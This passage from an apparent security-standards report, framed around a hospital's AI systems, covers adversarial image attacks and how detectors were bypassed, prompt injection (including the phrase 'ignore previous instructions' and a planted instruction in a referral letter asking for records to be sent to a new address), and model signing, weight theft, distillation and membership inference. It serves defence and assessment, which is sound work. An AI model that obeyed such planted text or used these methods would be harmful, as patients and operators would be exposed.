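All pixel values from 94 to 110 become 102, so if an attacker changes a pixel from 100 to 101, the classifier still receives 102.

An attacker who is allowed a shift of 8 does much better. Lowering 100 by 8 gives 92, which the software rounds to 85. Raising 104 by 8 gives 112, which becomes 119. Of the 17 values that round to 102, only 102 itself stays put whichever way the attacker pushes. In general, a shift of $s$ levels, for $s$ up to 8, can move

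$$\frac{2s}{17}$$

of the values to a different level. That is 12% for a shift of one and 94% for a shift of eight, or 240 of the 256 possible values. Each pixel that moves also moves by a full 17 levels, so the rounding more than doubles the attacker's change. A shift of 8 is about 3% of the range from black to white, which would be hard to see.

The rounding also affects scans that nobody has tampered with. Xu and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures from 94.8% to 93.1%. A nodule that differs from the surrounding tissue by only a few grey levels could disappear.

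### Feature squeezing and its attackers

Xu and colleagues did not recommend rounding on its own. Their method, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image and again on a simplified ("squeezed") copy, then compares the two sets of probabilities. If $g(x)$ is the list of probabilities for the original and $g(x_{sq})$ the list for the copy, the score is

$$\|g(x)-g(x_{sq})\|_1,$$

the sum of the differences, which can range from 0 to 2. Suppose the classifier gives an X-ray a 10% chance of showing a nodule and a 90% chance of not showing one, but gives the rounded copy 80% and 20%. The differences are 0.7 and 0.7, so the score is 1.4. The thresholds for colour photographs were between 1.1 and 1.3, and an image with this score would have set off the alarm.

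The detector scored each image using several kinds of squeezing, including blurring, and kept the highest score. Xu and colleagues set each threshold so that about 5% of normal images would exceed it. The detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. It also wrongly flagged 8% of normal ImageNet images. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a hospital that takes 400 X-rays a day would have 20 false alarms a day, though it would probably go years without an attack.

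None of these attackers knew about the squeezing. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested an early version of the method against an attacker who did. When MNIST digits were reduced to 16 levels, the attack succeeded on every image with an average change of 1.39 (Euclidean distance, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 1.38 without squeezing. Some blurring filters made the attack slightly easier. Reducing the digits to pure black and white raised the necessary change to 3.86. The combined detector was not much stronger than its best component.

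Xu and colleagues replied in the final version of their paper that, with a better classifier and a much stricter threshold, the same attack succeeded on 68% of digits, and on only 1% if no pixel could change by more than 0.3 of the full range. Varying the rounding at random reduced the 68% success rate to 17%. The rate rose to about 47% when the attacker targeted several possible roundings at once, though many of the resulting images looked suspicious.

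In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) then beat the detector without designing an attack specifically for it. A standard attack stops when the classifier barely gives the wrong answer, and a little rounding can restore the right one. Sharma and Chen kept the attack running until the classifier was confident in the wrong answer. On MNIST, one attack's success rate rose from 0% at the original setting to 87% at the strongest.

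The limit of 0.3 would have ruled out those digits, because single pixels had changed by more than 0.8. It wouldn't have helped with the colour photographs in CIFAR-10, where one of the attacks beat the detector on all 100 images and the largest pixel change averaged 0.07, or about 18 grey levels. So feature squeezing kept some value for digits, provided the attacker stayed within the limit, but very little for pictures like those people would want to classify.

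### Why detectors keep failing

These defeats reflect the difficulty of detecting altered images, as well as any flaws in the early detectors' design. A detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ for a clean image if the system classifies the image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within $\epsilon$ of it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with such a detector can turn it into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

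The construction is short. Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, giving $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the new classifier uses its answer. If not, the new classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts. There must be at least one, because $x$ itself is in that region. And any image $x'$ that the search finds has the correct label, because

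$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le \epsilon,$$

and within $\epsilon$ of $x$ the detector accepts nothing it would get wrong.

The search would take far too much computation for a real product, but the theorem gives an assessor a way to judge a supplier's claim. Suppose a supplier claims that its detector correctly handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images when every pixel can change by up to 8 levels out of 255. That implies that a classifier exists with 90% accuracy against changes of up to 4 levels. When Tramèr wrote, the best such classifier reached about 79% without extra training data, so the supplier would be implicitly claiming a breakthrough.

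Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the detection rates claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than anyone had built. Tramèr finds this implausible even though the implied classifiers are allowed unlimited computation, because robustness seems to be limited more by data than by computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. The argument rests on what was known at the time, and it would weaken if someone found a way to make classifiers robust by using more computation. For now it is a good reason to treat a remarkable detection rate as a probable testing error.

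### Detectors since then

Newer papers at least test against attackers who know about the detector. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) does so for a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a classifier's layers. *GraphRectify* (2026), which covers moving a detector from one classifier to another, ends with tests of attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports consistently good results on three image collections when the detector had trained on the same kind of attack. A buyer should ask about the paper's separate evaluation with attackers who know about the detector.

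Some detectors compare a series of queries to look for signs of an attack. An attacker without the weights usually has to submit many similar images and watch how the answers change, which gives these detectors a pattern to find. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack on such a detector succeeded only by adding so much noise that the images were no longer convincing. The hospital could use such a detector against a partner clinic that probes its classifier, but someone who had stolen the weights could do all the probing on their own copy and submit a single image.

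Progress has been slow. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines provable guarantees with practical robustness at the scale of deployed systems that handle both images and text. A standard can reasonably require an alarm for suspicious inputs, as long as the supplier reports its false alarms and its detection rate against an informed attacker, but it should not let the supplier count the alarm as the defence. Training the classifier to resist crafted images is a separate approach that also has limits.

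### Why a prompt is not a database query

An attacker can openly include a sentence addressed to the drafting model in a referral letter, because an attack through text doesn't have to be hidden in small numerical changes.

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. Suppose a receptionist types a patient's name into a search box, and the software pastes it into a command in SQL, the usual language for database queries. Someone who types SQL instead of a name can make the database run it. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the software sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and the database treats whatever arrives in the slot as a value, never as a command. If someone types SQL into the box, the database searches for a patient with that text as a name and finds none.

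A language model has no such slot. The software joins the hospital's instructions and the referral letter into one sequence of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, and the model calculates

$$p(t_{n+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_n),$$

the probability of each possible next token. The developer knows that the first 200 tokens are orders and the rest is somebody's letter, but the calculation doesn't enforce the difference. Developers can put a label such as "the following is only data" in front of the letter. The label consists of tokens too, and it affects the probabilities without guaranteeing anything.

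In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection because the comparison leads security staff to expect an equally complete fix. He thinks a complete fix for prompt injection may never exist.

The most obvious substitute is a filter. A simple one blocks letters that contain phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can reword them in many ways. It would also block some honest letters. A doctor who has sent the wrong dose might write "please disregard my previous letter", and most referral letters contain instructions to somebody, such as a request to repeat the scan in three months. To separate these from attacks, the filter has to determine whom each sentence is meant to influence, which is the same judgement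 that the drafting model gets wrong.

Some measures lower the chance of a successful injection. David C mentions Microsoft's finding that marking outside text as data makes attacks harder, and developers also train models to prioritize the operator's instructions. These measures are cheap, and the hospital should use them. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and a standard should probably avoid that verb too.

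### Limiting what the text can cause

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with extensive permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. If the drafting model can send messages, and anyone who writes a referral letter can influence it, in the worst case the hospital has let every letter writer send messages in its name.

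He relays a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An outside doctor cannot search the hospital's records, so the model shouldn't be able to search them while it reads that doctor's letter. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so persuasive text cannot override it. The rule is rather strict, however, because it blocks some useful tasks that need both an outsider's text and a permission the outsider lacks.

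Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH proposed CaMeL in 2025 to allow such tasks. David C describes their paper as one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design. Suppose a doctor at the hospital asks the system to find the date of a patient's last scan in the referral letters, put it in a note with today's finding, and send the note to the patient's GP. The system would work as follows.

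1. A planning model receives the doctor's request and nothing else. It writes the steps as a short program: fetch the letters, extract the date, write the note, look up the GP's address, send.
2. A second model reads the letters and returns the date. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything or open another record.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from. If the program combines two values, the result carries the labels of both.
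4. Before each action with consequences, the software compares the labels with the hospital's rules. One rule might be that the recipient's address has to come from the hospital's own directory.

Suppose a referral letter contains a planted instruction to send the patient's full record to a new address. The instruction reaches the second model but not the planning model. It may cause the second model to return the new address instead of a date, but the program has no step that sends the record, and the letter cannot add one. If a less careful program took the GP's address from the letter, the label would show this at step 4, and the software would block the message or ask the doctor.

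The labels are much older than language models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites research from 1976 and 1977 on tracking the flow of secret information through ordinary programs. CaMeL adds an arrangement of language models that makes such tracking possible.

### What data-flow limits leave open

The design protects actions better than content. If the planted letter gives a false date, the second model reports it and the program puts it in the note. Every rule allows this because the doctor asked for a date from the letters. A false statement that a biopsy was benign would get into the note the same way. The software could print the source next to each such statement, which would at least help the doctor who checks the note.

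The design also depends on the request being trustworthy. If a doctor pastes an outsider's email into the request, the planning model reads text that an attacker may have written. Requests such as "do whatever this email asks" pose the same problem, because the steps depend on the email's contents. The system has to refuse them or let untrusted text influence the plan.

Someone also has to write the rules, and harmful actions get through if they are too loose. Rules that are too strict make the software ask for approval so often that most people will click "yes" without reading. A benchmark for such a design has to report how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes as well as how many attacks succeed, since an agent that did nothing would resist every attack. AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools, is often used to measure both.

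Other researchers have taken up the same approach. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts 41 papers on defences into three levels and lists data-flow control and access control among the strategies. Several later designs tie permission to the source of the text. *ROPE* (2026) is about enforcing policies by origin, and *PACE* (2026) is about enforcing an agent's capabilities by provenance. *Conflux* (2026) is about preventing privilege escalation, in which an agent ends up with permissions that nobody meant to give it. It would be premature for a standard to name any one of these designs, especially as researchers have only recently begun to study adaptive attacks on this family of defences.

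A standard could instead require the operator to list every action the system can take after reading untrusted text, and to name the rule outside the model that limits each one. An assessor can read the list, plant an instruction in a test letter and watch which actions the software allows. A short list is easier to defend. If the hospital's model only needs to write drafts, the hospital can leave out the sending tool and have the doctor send them.

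## How should model files and weights be protected?

Limits on a model's inputs and actions depend on the hospital running the model it tested. That model is a folder of files on a server. An attacker who reaches the folder can steal the weights by copying them, and the hospital may never notice because its own copy keeps working. The attacker can also tamper with the weights, which changes the classifier's answers, or hide malicious code in a model file. This code attacks the computer that opens the file, though the model may still work perfectly.

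No single defence protects model files against tampering, theft and malicious code. Checking a file's hash can reveal tampering but not theft, because copying a file doesn't change its hash. Encrypting stored files hinders a thief, but it doesn't help if a file already contained malicious code. An attacker who steals a model can also prepare evasion attacks more easily.

### Model files that run code

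Many developers save models with pickle, a standard way of storing objects in Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of these can make Python call a function. These calls normally do things like create a grid of the right size for the weights, but an attacker can write a file that calls a function to run a command on the computer while the file is loading. A hospital that follows ETSI's requirement to re-run evaluations on released models (provision 5.2.3-3) could set off the attack by loading the file to test it, so it should run the test on an isolated computer with no patient data.

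Loading software can refuse to call most functions, but then somebody has to keep dangerous ones off the permitted list. A format that stores only numbers avoids the problem. In one such format, safetensors, the file begins with a header that gives each block of weights a name, a number type, a shape, and start and end positions. The rest of the file is numbers. If a block has dimensions $d_1,\dots,d_k$, uses $s$ bytes per number and runs from position $a$ to position $b$, the loader can check that

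$$b-a=s\,d_1d_2\cdots d_k.$$

A 512 by 256 grid of two-byte numbers must take up 262,144 bytes. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader only copies numbers into memory.

A bug in the loader could still let an attacker in. The folder may also contain Python code that defines an unusual architecture, and some libraries will download and run that code if the user allows it. The hospital can avoid this by choosing a model whose architecture its library already includes.

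EN 304 223 has no provision on file formats, though its general requirement to follow secure supply chain processes might cover them. A standard could require developers to distribute weights in a format that cannot carry executable code, which would stop attacks that rely on code in the weights file. Developers can convert most existing models to such a format, and an assessor can check the files with a short script.

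### What the publisher signs

A file that contains only numbers can still come from the wrong person. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a way to tie a whole model folder to its publisher. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, developed the format with companies including Google and NVIDIA. The publisher's software hashes every file in the folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. It then signs the complete list:

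$$M=\big((p_1,H(F_1)),\dots,(p_n,H(F_n))\big),\qquad \sigma=\text{Sign}_k(M).$$

Here $p_i$ is the name of file $F_i$, $H$ is the hash function and $k$ is the publisher's secret key. The hospital hashes the files it received, compares the results with $M$, and checks the signature $\sigma$ with the publisher's public key. The signature is in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

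One signature over the whole list of file hashes gives better protection than a signature on each file. Suppose the supplier corrects a fault in version 2 of its model, and an intruder puts the old weights next to the new settings. Every file would pass a check of its own signature, but the hash of the old weights isn't on the list for version 2. An intruder could still replace the entire folder with version 1 and its valid signature, so the hospital has to record which version it expects.

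It also has to specify whose signature it expects, because anyone can sign a model. OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) describes look-alike copies of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, a site where developers download models and datasets. Security researchers had uploaded malicious models to show that a familiar name is not enough to trust a model. Such a copy could carry a valid signature from whoever uploaded it.

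Publishers can sign models with an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a service that lets them log in to an account instead of keeping a long-lived key. In the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model has to enter the signer's expected identity and the login service that confirms it. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to look for a particular IBM email address. An attacker who takes over the account for that address could still sign a malicious model in IBM's name.

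OpenSSF wants users to check a model's signature when the model is uploaded to a download site, when it is selected for an application, and when it is used as the starting point for another model. The hospital should therefore check its base model before fine-tuning and sign the fine-tuned version. Maruseac hopes that libraries such as PyTorch will eventually check signatures before loading a model and stop if the check fails, which would protect users who forget to check.

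### A valid signature on a bad model

A signature covers whatever was in the files when the publisher signed them. It will be valid even if the supplier unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents or deliberately planted a backdoor. Maruseac also mentions interns who sabotaged a colleague's training job by altering a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Training resumed from the altered checkpoint and produced a less accurate model. A signature added only at the end of training would still have been valid. Signing every checkpoint and checking the signature before training resumes would expose such a change, unless the saboteur could also sign checkpoints.

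Maruseac says that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious, and that users find out only when they run it. If the model has a backdoor, even running it may not reveal the problem.

A signature identifies who supplied a bad model, and it can also support a record of the model's history. OpenSSF is working on a second version of its format that would include signed claims about how a developer tested a model or which model it came from. For example, one claim might be that model B is a quantised version of model A. The hospital would want to know this because some models become harmful only after quantisation, but it would still have to test model B. OpenSSF also has a tool, GUAC, that could use these records to list every model affected by a bad dataset.

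The details of the new format are not settled. One proposal puts each claim on its own line of a file, but Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line. The first version also caused trouble because it did not support a test format that some early users had adopted. IBM describes its model signing as experimental. A standard should therefore require a signature over the complete list of files, without naming a version of the OpenSSF format.

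### How ETSI's provisions fit

ETSI's provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release hashes so that others can verify "the authenticity of the components". A hash alone cannot do this if an intruder can replace both the file and its published hash. An OpenSSF signature would probably satisfy the provision, because the signed list contains the hashes, so requiring the signature would add little work for developers. The provision also doesn't require anyone to check the hashes, which was a weak point with the image datasets too.

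To limit who can reach the files, Provision 5.2.2-3 requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical controls that keep them separate and give each person or program only the access it needs. An engineer who maintains the hospital's booking page, for example, should not be able to overwrite the classifier. When the hospital retrains the classifier each month, corrected cases go into the training environment and new weights come out. The production server should accept those weights only if the training team has signed them.

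The provision also says that non-public training data "shall only be present in the training and development environments". ETSI presumably means only the copies prepared for training, because a literal reading would stop the hospital from keeping an X-ray in the patient's record after training on it. The provision sets no such limit for weights, which must be on the production server for the classifier to work.

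The duty to re-run evaluations in provision 5.2.3-3 works best together with a signature, because the supplier's test results apply to one exact set of files and the signature lets the hospital confirm that it is testing the same set. However, the provision covers "released models", and a version that the hospital compresses for its own hardware may not count as one. Elsewhere ETSI recommends new security tests after major updates but doesn't require them. Because quantisation can change how a model behaves, a standard should require the hospital to test the compressed files it will actually run.

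None of these provisions specifies how hard the weights should be to steal. ETSI provision 5.2.1-4.2 addresses this by requiring "proportionate protections" for weights that could be confidential, but it doesn't specify what kind of attacker the protections should be proportionate to.

### RAND's attackers and levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), examines how to protect the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, from theft. Published estimates put the cost of training at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, so a thief avoids the training cost and pays only to use the model. The thief can also run it without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which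 a leading model leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on models from Meta and Mistral.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and searched the literature for ways to reach and copy weights. They included a route if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully on a real system. They also included new attacks that most of the experts who commented considered likely, and attacks that several experts said had happened in secret. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* reports a total of 38 routes in nine categories. The first two categories are running unauthorised code, such as by exploiting an unpatched server to run a program, and compromising existing credentials, such as by logging in with an engineer's stolen password.

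RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their skills and resources and defined five security levels to match. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 should stop organised criminals and insiders. Level 4 should withstand ordinary operations by the leading state cyber agencies, and level 5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable of these agencies. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, describes the recommended measures as preliminary benchmarks in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

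The scores for how easily each class of attacker could use each route are rough averages of expert opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. That is a reasonable way to catch bad estimates, but it cannot give a failure rate for a level, so an assessor could confirm that a developer had the measures for level 3 without knowing how likely a criminal group would be to get past them.

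RAND warned in 2024 that adequate security would need investment well beyond what developers seemed likely to make. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the levels to the methods and know-how behind AI systems, which are harder to protect because some of them can leak in a brief conversation. RAND says there that the measures for the lower levels resemble good industry practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", but this doesn't establish that any particular developer has reached one of those levels. A buyer or regulator who needs to know should ask for the results of an outside test and the class of attacker that the testers imitated.

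The hospital can borrow RAND's method but should not simply adopt its levels, because RAND wrote them for models whose theft could threaten public safety. The hospital's classifier may interest a competitor, a criminal group that wants patient data, or a dishonest employee, but a state agency is unlikely to make stealing it a top priority. A standard could require every developer with confidential weights to name the attackers it intends to stop and explain why stronger ones are out of scope. An assessor could then use that statement to judge whether the protection is "proportionate".

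### Access, outgoing data and encrypted memory

Most people who use a model never need to read its weights. A radiologist needs the classifier's answer, and an engineer who monitors its speed needs a few measurements. RAND suggests giving them interfaces that make copying the weights difficult, and lists such interfaces among its measures for level 3. The hospital could go further and require two people to approve any direct access to the weights file. This takes staff time, and is most inconvenient when the classifier fails at night and only one engineer is on duty. An emergency account would solve that problem but give an attacker another way in, so its use should set off an alarm.

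A limit on outgoing data works in a different way. It assumes that an intruder may reach the weights and makes it slow to get them out. If the weights take up $S$ bytes and the server can send at most $R$ bytes a day, copying them over the network takes at least

$$T=\frac{S}{R}$$

days, unless the thief can compress them. Suppose the hospital's server sends 1,000 letters a day at about 3 kilobytes each, or 3 megabytes in all. A cap of 30 megabytes a day would leave plenty of room. At that rate, a model of one terabyte would take about 91 years to copy, but a classifier of 100 megabytes would be gone in four days. The method therefore suits frontier models, which RAND says can reach terabytes, much better than it suits the hospital's classifier.

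A single cap on outgoing data doesn't protect the weights of a large provider's model. If its servers send a billion answers of 3 kilobytes a day, that is 3 terabytes of legitimate traffic, three times the size of a 1-terabyte model. A cap high enough to allow that traffic would also let the weights out. The provider has to set limits for each machine that holds weights and check that the outgoing data looks like answers. These limits don't prevent someone from stealing a disk, and they slow down legitimate work such as moving a model to a new data centre. Any exception for such work needs its own protection.

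Encryption protects weights on a disk or on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt them before calculating with them. An intruder who controls the operating system can then read them from memory. Confidential computing removes much of this risk. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the operating system cannot read, and encrypts whatever leaves that area. Before the weights arrive, the processor produces a signed statement containing a hash of the software in the area. A separate key server compares the hash with an approved value and sends the decryption key only if they match.

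The hospital could use this to run its classifier on a cloud company's computers without letting that company's staff read the weights. The computers would need suitable chips, and the encryption and extra transfers can slow the system down. Faults are harder to find because engineers can't freely inspect the memory. Every software update changes the hash, so someone has to approve the new value. The hospital also has to trust the chip maker, and flaws in the approved software could still leak the weights. Encrypted memory doesn't prevent a partner clinic from trying to copy the classifier's behaviour through ordinary queries.

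For the hospital, strict access rules and an alarm on unusual transfers are probably worth the cost. Confidential computing would make more sense if the hospital moved the classifier to an outside data centre. A standard that required it everywhere would force small developers to buy special hardware even when a locked server room and a short list of users would be enough.

### Weights that anyone can download

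Secrecy rules cannot apply to weights that a developer has already published. RAND excludes such models because securing particular copies no longer has any value. The developer can remove its own copy but cannot recall everyone else's, so it has to weigh the risk before publishing. The hospital's base model is public, but its fine-tuned version is not, and may reveal something about the patients whose scans it was trained on. The hospital should therefore keep the fine-tuned weights confidential.

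Published weights still need protection against tampering, perhaps more than secret ones, because many people copy and redistribute them, and one altered file can reach thousands of users. Hashes, signatures and safe file formats all work even when the weights are public.

In July 2026 an intruder broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and had verified that its container images and software packages were clean. The finding for models is weaker, because a lack of evidence of tampering does not verify that the files are unchanged. A hospital with a publisher's signature for its base model could have checked its own copy on the day of the announcement.

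## How much may a model reveal through its answers?

A partner clinic that uses the hospital's X-ray classifier can learn about the model without stealing its weights file. Answers can leak three things: the model itself (model extraction), whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data (membership inference), and, if the model writes text, verbatim passages of the training data (training-data extraction). These attacks need very different numbers of queries, so a query limit can stop one without affecting another.

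### Training a copy on the answers

Suppose the clinic wants its own classifier but doesn't want to pay radiologists for labels. It sends $n$ X-rays to the hospital, records the scores $f_w(x_i)$, and trains a new model with weights $v$ to make

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_v(x_i),\,f_w(x_i)\big)$$

small. This is the ordinary training formula with the hospital's answer in place of the correct label. Developers call the method distillation, and often use it on their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

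A clinic trying to copy a hospital's classifier learns more from "70% nodule, 25% scar, 5% normal" than from "nodule", so the hospital could slow the copying by returning only the most likely finding. But a radiologist at an honest clinic would want to know that the classifier gave "scar" a 25% probability.

A copy made this way does roughly the same job as the original but has different weights. Recovering the original weights is harder. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the weights of one layer in each of several commercial language models.

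Their attack uses the last step of the calculation. The model has by then turned the prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, $g(p)$. It multiplies this list by a table of weights $W$ to get a score for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary:

$$z = W\,g(p).$$

The vocabulary size $l$ is much larger than the model's width $h$. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, $l$ is 32,000 and $h$ is between 4,096 and 8,192. Every list of $l$ scores is a mixture of the same $h$ columns of $W$, so once an attacker has collected $h$ independent lists, each new one is a combination of those. The attacker can therefore find $h$ by counting the independent lists. The same calculation gives $W$, except for an unknown $h \times h$ matrix that mixes its columns.

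No commercial interface returned all the scores, but some returned the probabilities of the top few tokens and let users raise or lower any token's score. The researchers could reconstruct the full list by combining these two features. They recovered the whole table for OpenAI's ada model for $4 and for babbage for $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they found only the width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the table would have cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the widths.

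The table is a small part of a model, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack. One proposed fix is to stop users from combining the two features in one query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The hospital can apply the same idea by leaving out any output that its partner clinics don't need.

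### Copying on an industrial scale

In 2026, developers described copying campaigns far larger than any laboratory experiment. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

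One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. A network of that size would also defeat a per-account rate limit meant to prevent the weight-recovery attack. Recovering ada's table took up to 20 million queries. With a limit of 10,000 queries a day per account, one account would need up to 2,000 days, but 20,000 accounts would need less than three hours.

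Anthropic says it detected the campaigns by comparing accounts and finding shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of similar prompts about the same narrow skill. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, adds that the copiers spread their requests over several providers so that none would see the whole campaign. The agencies recommend improving detection, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. The hospital should not alter answers, because a suspicious query may still contain a real patient's X-ray.

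People trying to copy a model especially want its reasoning, the working it writes before its final answer, which providers often hide from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how operators manipulated its models into reproducing hidden reasoning without breaking the encryption protecting it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 such requests from over 4,000 users during a surge on 24 and 25 July. Each user sent fewer than four on average, so no practical rate limit would have caught them.

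Outsiders can't easily check who was behind these campaigns. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for linking part of the July campaign to Moonshot, and Moonshot has denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Later claims that Chinese companies copied GPT-6 Astra rest largely on anonymous sources, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse. However, the accounts agree fairly well on the method, which matters more for a standard than who used it.

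Developers now report defences that go well beyond rate limits. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new measures cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists a classifier that blocks extraction attempts, restrictions on moving reasoning between accounts, bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the success rate of attacks that target reasoning from an earlier prompt fell from 54.0% to 0.2%.

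Both companies measured their own defences. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long its measures will hold up against new techniques, and that it now also charges honest users when it blocks their queries by mistake. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate is per request, Anthropic could still wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million honest requests.

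Even when a provider hides a model's reasoning, copiers can still train on its final answers. Some copiers buy logs of other people's conversations with the model instead of querying it themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The provider then sees only normal customer use.

### Was this patient's scan in the training data?

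A classifier often assigns higher confidence to images it trained on than to similar new ones. In a membership inference attack, the attacker computes a score $T(f,x)$ for a record $x$, such as the confidence of the classifier $f$ in the right answer, and labels $x$ a member of the training set if the score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack identifies. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members.

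Average accuracy is a poor measure of such an attack. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients, and 100 of them took part in the rare-disease study that supplied the training data. The clinic tries two attacks:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60 | 3,960 |
| Attack B | 5% | 0.1% | 52% | 5 | about 10 |

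Attack A is more accurate, but only 1.5% of the patients it flags were in the study, so it reveals almost nothing about any of them. About a third of the patients flagged by attack B were in the study, so the attack raises the probability that a flagged patient has the disease from 1% to about 33%, which is a serious leak.

Membership inference attacks are more practical than Rezaei and Liu (2020) concluded in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*. They found that the attacks of the time could not combine high accuracy with few false alarms, and called them fundamentally impractical because most records in the world are non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, agreed that most earlier attacks did badly at low false-positive rates. They proposed measuring the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%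 or less, and built an attack that was ten times as powerful in that range. The attacker trains models on similar data to estimate how likely the observed score would be if the target model had trained on the record, and how likely if it hadn't, then compares the two. This training happens on the attacker's computers, so the hospital may see only one query per patient.

### The dispute over language models

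Authors and publishers want to use membership inference to prove that a company trained a language model on their work. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that such proof is unsound because nobody outside the company can estimate the test's false-positive rate. Estimating it requires knowing how often the test returns "member" for models trained without the work, and outsiders have neither the training data nor a way to repeat the training.

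Texts that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training ended, are convenient for trying the test, but they differ from the older texts in more than membership. They mention new people and events, so a test that only detected new names would seem to work.

The paper allows three exceptions. The data's owner may have watermarked it, the model may reproduce a long passage of it, or the data may include a random canary, which is an invented record added before training. Suppose the hospital writes 1,000 versions of an invented patient letter that differ only in a random number, picks one at random and trains the model on it. It then ranks all 1,000 by the model's loss. If the model has learned nothing about the chosen letter, that letter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so testing whether it ranks first has a known FPR of 0.1%.

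The hospital can repeat this with 200 invented patients. If the chosen letter comes first for 10 of them, the true positive rate (TPR) is 5%. A developer that plants canaries before training starts can therefore measure a leak that an outsider could not prove.

### Whole books from deployed models

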